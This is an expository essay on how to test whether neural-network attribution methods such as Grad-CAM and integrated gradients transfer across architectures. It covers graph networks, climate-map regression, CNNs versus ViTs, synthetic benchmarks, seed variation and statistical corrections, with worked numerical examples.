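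Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found what seems to be a real case of networks solving the same task in different ways. They trained three graph networks on four planted-motif datasets, and all three reached 100% accuracy. Two of them, GIN and GC, are convolutional, with trained weights in each layer. The third, GESN, repeatedly applies one set of random weights, and only its final readout is trained.

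In three of the datasets, the average number of edges per node also separates the classes perfectly. In one of them, the motif is a house with six edges for one class and a ring of five nodes and five edges for the other. In a graph with 25 nodes, the extra edge raises the average from 2 to 2.08, which matches the averages that Fontanesi and colleagues report. A network can therefore classify every graph from this average alone, without recognising a house.

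The researchers made a second answer key that marks the nodes with the most edges, and scored the explanations against both keys. The table shows scores for class activation mapping, which splits the output into one contribution per node. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | GESN: motif | GESN: edge count | GIN: motif | GIN: edge count | GC: motif | GC: edge count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
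| Grid or no grid | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| House or ring | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Grid and house, or only one | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Class activation mapping scores poorly on GESN with the motif key but perfectly with the other key, so the more likely explanation is that GESN counts edges. Anyone who had only the motif key would conclude that the method transfers poorly to GESN.

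The evidence about the other two networks is less clear than Fontanesi and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the convolutional networks learned the motifs, but GC fits the edge-count key better on the house-or-ring dataset. Integrated gradients scores at least 0.95 against the edge-count key for all three networks on two of the datasets. They attribute this to the method, arguing that nodes with many edges have more influence when the input features are constant. They may be right, but their reasoning is circular, because they use explanations to work out what the networks do and then use that to judge explanations. An intervention would avoid this problem. Adding one edge far from the ring raises the average to 2.08, which should change the answer of a network that counts edges but not of one that detects houses.

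### Regression on climate maps

Climate researchers often predict a quantity instead of a class, which makes some attribution problems easier. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, by Mamalakis and colleagues, builds a benchmark from synthetic maps of sea-surface temperature. The target is a sum $f = \sum_i C_i(x_i)$, in which each location contributes its own function of the local temperature. Replacing $x_i$ with a baseline value $x'_i$ changes the output by $C_i(x_i) - C_i(x'_i)$, regardless of the temperatures elsewhere. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore agree exactly on the true function, so we don't need a rule for dividing credit between locations. The trained network only approximates that function, so attributions that are correct for the function may not be exactly correct for the network. The benchmark also can't reveal the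 double counting that products cause, because the true function has no products between locations.

In regression, the baseline is still a choice, but its meaning is easier to see than for a photograph. Explaining why a year was warm relative to the long-term average is different from explaining why it was warm relative to a pre-industrial climate. In *Carefully Choose the Baseline* (2022), Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff showed that attributions for a network that predicts global warming from temperature maps differ substantially between baselines, because each baseline corresponds to a different scientific question.

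### Tools that did transfer

Some interpretability tools other than attribution methods have moved between architectures with much less trouble. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied three techniques developed for transformer language models to two modern recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV. The first steers a model by adding a vector to its internal activations. The second, the tuned lens, extracts the model's provisional next-word prediction from an intermediate layer. The third fits a simple classifier to recover the correct answer from the activations of a model trained to give wrong ones. Most of these techniques also worked on the recurrent models.

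The architectures share the structure that these tools need. In all of them, each layer adds an update to a running vector for every token:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

In a transformer, $F_l$ contains attention, and in Mamba it contains a recurrence. The tuned lens reads $h_l$ and steering adds a vector to it, so neither has to account for what happens inside $F_l$. Gradient×input and LRP, however, have to propagate attributions back through every $F_l$, including any products, softmaxes and normalisation layers it contains. MambaLRP, for example, needed a separate fix for the recurrence.

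Researchers also fit the three techniques to each network. They compute the steering vector from the network's own activations and train the lens and the classifier on that network, whereas Grad-CAM applies the same formula to every network. The three techniques' success is also easier to check, since researchers can observe whether steering changes the network's behaviour.

The tuned lens can show which word a model favours halfway through its layers, but not which words of the prompt led to it, which is what attribution methods try to estimate. A classifier may also recover information that the model stores but never uses. Paulo and colleagues' results are good evidence that interpretability tools can transfer when they depend only on structure that the architectures share, but they don't show that an attribution method that works on a transformer will also work on Mamba.

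## How should a transfer test with known reasoning be run?

To test transfer, a researcher can train several networks of each architecture on one task, confirm by intervention that they all follow the same rule, and then run the attribution method on each. The same features then determine every network's output, so different reasoning can't explain a lower score on the new architecture. No published standard covers the whole procedure, but existing benchmarks and guidance from 2025 and 2026 supply most of its parts.

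### One task and one rule

SMERF's 64×64-pixel images are a good starting point. They show up to three objects in random places: a letter, a 10×10 box and a 4×4 box. Under the most useful rule, the label is positive only if both boxes are present. The letter never matters under this rule, so it gets zero credit however credit is shared. Random placement prevents a map that always highlights the centre from scoring well.

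On a plain black background, an edge filter can pass the test without using any network. A filter that marks the outermost pixels of each object marks 36 pixels on the large box and 12 on the small one. If the letter's outline has 40 pixels, the filter's relevance mass is 48/88, or 0.55, which is above the 0.5 that *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* counts as success. Textured backgrounds remove most of this advantage, as long as both labels have the same distribution of backgrounds. Domeniconi and colleagues also used different background images for training and testing, so their networks couldn't succeed by memorising them.

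For time series, *xaitimesynth* generates similar data. It takes a background signal, adds a short feature that determines the class, and records where the feature is.

### Several networks of each architecture

The random seed sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that attributions can change with the seed, so a comparison of one CNN with one ViT can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the seed. Training with more seeds takes little compute on a task this small. SMERF's whole pipeline ran on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

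Lee and colleagues trained five networks per architecture to compare integrated gradients on CNNs and ViTs. The share of attribution inside the shape was much lower on the ViTs. It varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.02, so luck doesn't explain the gap. Training with more than one seed doesn't establish whether the method or the networks caused it, though. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points in both groups, so some networks had learned the task much better than others.

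Using several seeds also helps find biases in the attribution method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) used ten language models, fine-tuned with different seeds, to study preferences for certain words and positions. Attribution methods showed different preferences on the same model, so at least some of them add a bias of their own.

### Checking that the networks follow the rule

A network can have high overall accuracy and still break the rule on some combinations of objects. Under one of SMERF's conditional rules, average accuracy was 98.8%, but it was 90% on images with both boxes and the letter B.

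The check should therefore change one object at a time. SMERF has twelve combinations of objects, and 24 pairs of them differ in exactly one object. For each pair, the researcher takes a few hundred images, changes only that object and compares the network's outputs before and after. Swapping the background in the same way shows whether the network uses it.

This comparison should use the class score, because that is what attribution methods explain. A network's labels can follow the rule perfectly even if its score also depends on irrelevant objects. If removing a box lowers the score by 10 and removing the letter lowers it by 2, the label may depend only on the boxes, but a faithful map would still put some attribution on the letter. The researcher needs to set a tolerance before looking at any heatmaps. For example, they might require that changing an irrelevant object moves the score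 by at most 5% of the smallest change caused by removing a box.

The comparison should exclude networks that fail the check, and the report should include the number of failures for each architecture. If seven of ten ViTs fail, the other three may be unusual, and the test is weak evidence about ViTs in general.

In a transfer test, a network that relies on the letter needs a different answer key from one that relies on the boxes, and one key may be easier to match than the other. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues would object that even an inaccurate network has a correct explanation, which is a good argument when the aim is to judge a method on a single network. The dropped networks are still useful as a separate test. If a ViT relies on the letter, a correct method should show that.

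### Original settings first, then new ones

The first run should use the settings that worked on the CNN, since most users will do the same. The second should use settings tuned for each architecture, with as many configurations tried on the CNN as on the ViT, so that the ViT doesn't gain an advantage from extra tuning. The images and networks used for tuning must not appear in the final test.

Comparing the two runs shows how much of a failure comes from the settings. But tuning requires an answer key, which nobody has for a real model, so the first score is closer to what an ordinary user would get. The second shows what the method can do when tuned. A stricter test would tune the method on a simpler rule, such as one that depends only on the large box, and then score it on the rule that requires both.

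If the score is still low, the fault may lie in how the researcher ran the method. Sarpong and Commey propose a short protocol for investigating disagreements between methods, and most of it applies here:

1. Confirm that both runs explain the same output score and divide the input into the same units.
2. Compare the baselines and the definitions of a missing input.
3. Repeat the calculation with a larger budget to measure the approximation error. In one of their examples, integrated gradients with 200 steps differs by less than 1% from a reference with 2,000 steps.

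They treat a disagreement as substantive only if it remains after these checks. In their survey, they also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attribution studies. It covers the random seeds of sampling-based attribution methods but doesn't include training the network with several seeds, so a transfer study has to add that.

### Maps to compare with

A relevance mass is hard to interpret without comparing it to the scores of maps made without the network. A random map gives the chance level. A map that always highlights the centre shows whether the objects are placed too predictably, and an edge filter shows how high a score the image alone can produce. All three need the same processing as the real maps, including the same treatment of negative scores.

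It also helps to test findings from the trained network against alternatives such as the same architecture with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. The paper's title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social situations in a dead fish. In the paper's demonstration, an analysis without statistical correction found activations in an untrained language model that correlated with the sentiment of 300 movie-review sentences.

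A stricter alternative for attribution methods is to train a network with the same architecture on the same images, but with labels that depend only on the letter. If a method gives the boxes as much attribution for this network as for the network that uses the boxes, it is responding to the image and not to the rule.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A method that scores individual pixels, such as integrated gradients, explains CNNs and ViTs that all require both boxes. The boxes cover 100 + 16 = 116 of 4,096 pixels, so a random map has a relevance mass of $c = 0.028$. To remove chance from a relevance mass $m$, we compute

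$$m' = \frac{m - c}{1 - c}$$

which is 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one.

| Networks and settings | Relevance mass | With chance removed |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, original settings | 0.55 | 0.537 |
| ViT, original settings | 0.20 | 0.177 |
| ViT, retuned | 0.48 | 0.465 |

Retuning doesn't improve the CNN's score in this example. The method's score drops by 0.36 when it moves to the ViT. New settings recover 0.29, leaving a drop of 0.07, so the old settings caused about 80% of the apparent failure to transfer.

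Correcting for chance makes little difference here because the boxes are small. With object outlines that cover 18% of the image, the correction would lower a relevance mass of 0.55 to 0.45.

How well we can tell whether the remaining difference of 0.07 is real depends on the number of networks tested. With five networks per architecture and a standard deviation of 0.06 between networks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.16, so the method may have transferred completely. If a researcher tested only one CNN and one ViT on 1,000 images each, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between images, the standard error would be 0.011 and the researcher would probably report a highly significant difference. But that result would apply only to those two networks, not to CNNs and ViTs in general.

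### Networks as the sample

The sample has to match the claim. Ten seeds of one ViT design can support a claim about that design, but they count as only one case for a claim about transformers. Nishankar and colleagues therefore treated their eight networks, not their 1,000 images, as the sample, which gave them low statistical power. The smallest difference in average rank that counts as significant is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of networks, so halving it would take 32 networks. An easier way to gain power is to compare two or three methods chosen in advance instead of ranking eleven.

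The mean over all images can also hide a failure. Suppose a method, on images with both boxes, has a relevance mass of 0.9 without a letter and 0.4 with either an A or a B. The mean of the three combinations is 0.57, which looks like a success, but the method fails whenever there is a wrong object to highlight. The results should therefore include the score for the worst combination as well as the mean, and each combination should have enough images to make the worst score reliable (SMERF used 400 or 500).

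*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* also reports the share of attribution on irrelevant objects, which helps explain a low score. If 0.4 of the attribution falls on the boxes and 0.5 on the irrelevant letter, the method has highlighted the wrong object. If the boxes still get 0.4 but the letter gets only 0.05, most of the attribution is on the background, and the map may just be noisy or coarse.

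### The resolution ceiling

Some methods give one value to each patch of the image, and comparing them with methods that score individual pixels would penalise them for their coarser grid. If an 8×8 patch contains the whole 4×4 box, the box covers 16 of the patch's 64 pixels, so at most 25% of the patch's relevance can fall on the box, even if the method has found the right patch. If the box lies across the corner where four patches meet, it covers only 4 pixels of each, and the limit is about 6%.

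To correct for this, the researcher can compute the score that a perfect map would get on the same grid. Let $n_p$ be the number of relevant pixels in patch $p$, and $N$ their total. If every relevant pixel deserves equal credit, a perfect coarse map gives patch $p$ the share $n_p/N$ and spreads it over 64 pixels, of which $n_p$ are relevant. Its relevance mass is

$$u = \sum_p \frac{n_p}{N} \cdot \frac{n_p}{64}$$

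and the corrected score is $(m - c)/(u - c)$. If the software smooths coarse maps when it enlarges them, the perfect map has to go through the same step.

For the two boxes, $u$ averages about 0.49 over all positions relative to the grid. If the retuned ViT score of 0.48 had come from a method with one value per patch, it would have been nearly as good as that grid allows. But the correction depends on how credit is split between the boxes. If each box should get half the credit, the small box counts for more and $u$ falls to about 0.36. A coarse map can also exceed $u$ by concentrating on patches that the large box fills, so corrected scores can be above 1.

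Another option is to sum each map's values within the same patches, even for pixel-level methods, and count a patch as relevant if it contains part of a box. This treats all methods alike but ignores errors within a patch. It also raises the chance level from 2.8% to about 10%, because the boxes touch six or seven of the 64 patches on average.

A map read from an earlier layer has a finer grid. According to Domeniconi and colleagues, the last layers of common networks have 7×7 or 14×14 cells for a 224×224 image, while shallow layers can have 56×56. Shallow maps are noisier and less specific to the class, so the researchers multiply them by maps from deeper layers to clean them up. Combining maps this way may well be an improvement, but it is a different method and needs its own test.

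### Absent objects, redundant cues and shared credit

SMERF doesn't score images that are negative because a box is missing, and BEAM found that common methods don't show evidence from absence. According to *What is Missing?* (2026), they miss it because an object whose absence supports a class rarely appears in images of that class, so a map for that class usually has no object to highlight.

The paper's remedy is to compute the attribution for a class on images of other classes. In the box task, the researcher would explain the "negative" output on an image that contains both boxes, where a correct method should give the boxes negative scores. The researcher would need to keep the signs of the scores, which many evaluations discard by taking absolute values. The paper warns that negative scores don't prove that the network responds to absence, because noisy gradients can also produce them.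 To confirm that it does, the researcher could remove a box and check that the "negative" output rises.

When cues are redundant, so that either box is enough for a positive label, a check that changes one object at a time can miss both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions. Here, that means removing both boxes together as well as each one alone.

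If the boxes always appear together in training, one network may learn to use only the large box while another learns to use either. Both would have the same accuracy, and you could tell them apart only by testing them on images with a single box. The fairest way to score the maps is to accept any division of credit between cues the network uses. It's still better to keep redundant cues out of the main comparison, because Jiang and colleagues found that architectures differ in how many small sets of patches are enough for a prediction.

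When objects interact, there may be several correct ways to divide the credit between them. With three objects, the researcher can compute both occlusion and exact Shapley values from at most eight outputs of the network. For SMERF's image of a B and the large box under a conditional rule, occlusion gives the box all the credit, while Shapley values give it half. Any share from 0.5 to 1 is defensible, but 0.3 is wrong under both definitions. Fixing this range before running the methods prevents the researcher from choosing the definition that favours one of them. Sarpong and Commey similarly count dependence on the baseline as a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one.

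### What a pass or a fail means for a real model

If a method scores near chance on ViTs that follow the rule, even after retuning, the general claim that it works on ViTs is false. Some of its heatmaps on real ViTs may still be correct, because the failure extends to real networks only if they share its cause, as with failures on hand-built networks. Errors from Grad-CAM's averaging over positions can carry over, but a failure that comes from the small size of the test networks may not occur in larger ones. The most direct way to find the cause is to change one component of the network and repeat the test.

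If the method fails with its original settings but passes after retuning, people shouldn't use the original settings on that architecture. The new settings are a better starting point for a real model, but they may not suit one with many more layers and different training data.

A pass is evidence only that the method can recover this kind of rule on this kind of network. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* suggests treating scores on its synthetic images as a rough and optimistic upper bound for more complicated cases, and scores in its experiments did fall on photographic backgrounds. On a real model, a heatmap from a method that passed is therefore a hypothesis worth testing. If it highlights a text marker in the corner of a chest X-ray, an engineer can paint over the marker in a few hundred scans and see whether the predictions change. The evidence comes from this test, and the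 heatmap spares the engineer from testing every other region.

Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the real model's training data, confirm that the retrained model uses the shortcut, and check whether the explanation method finds it. This brings the test closer to the real model. Sarpong and Commey include such tests in their survey and caution that the planted shortcut has to match the fault people want to find. A method that finds a planted corner marker will probably find other small cues, but it could miss a faint texture spread over the whole scan.
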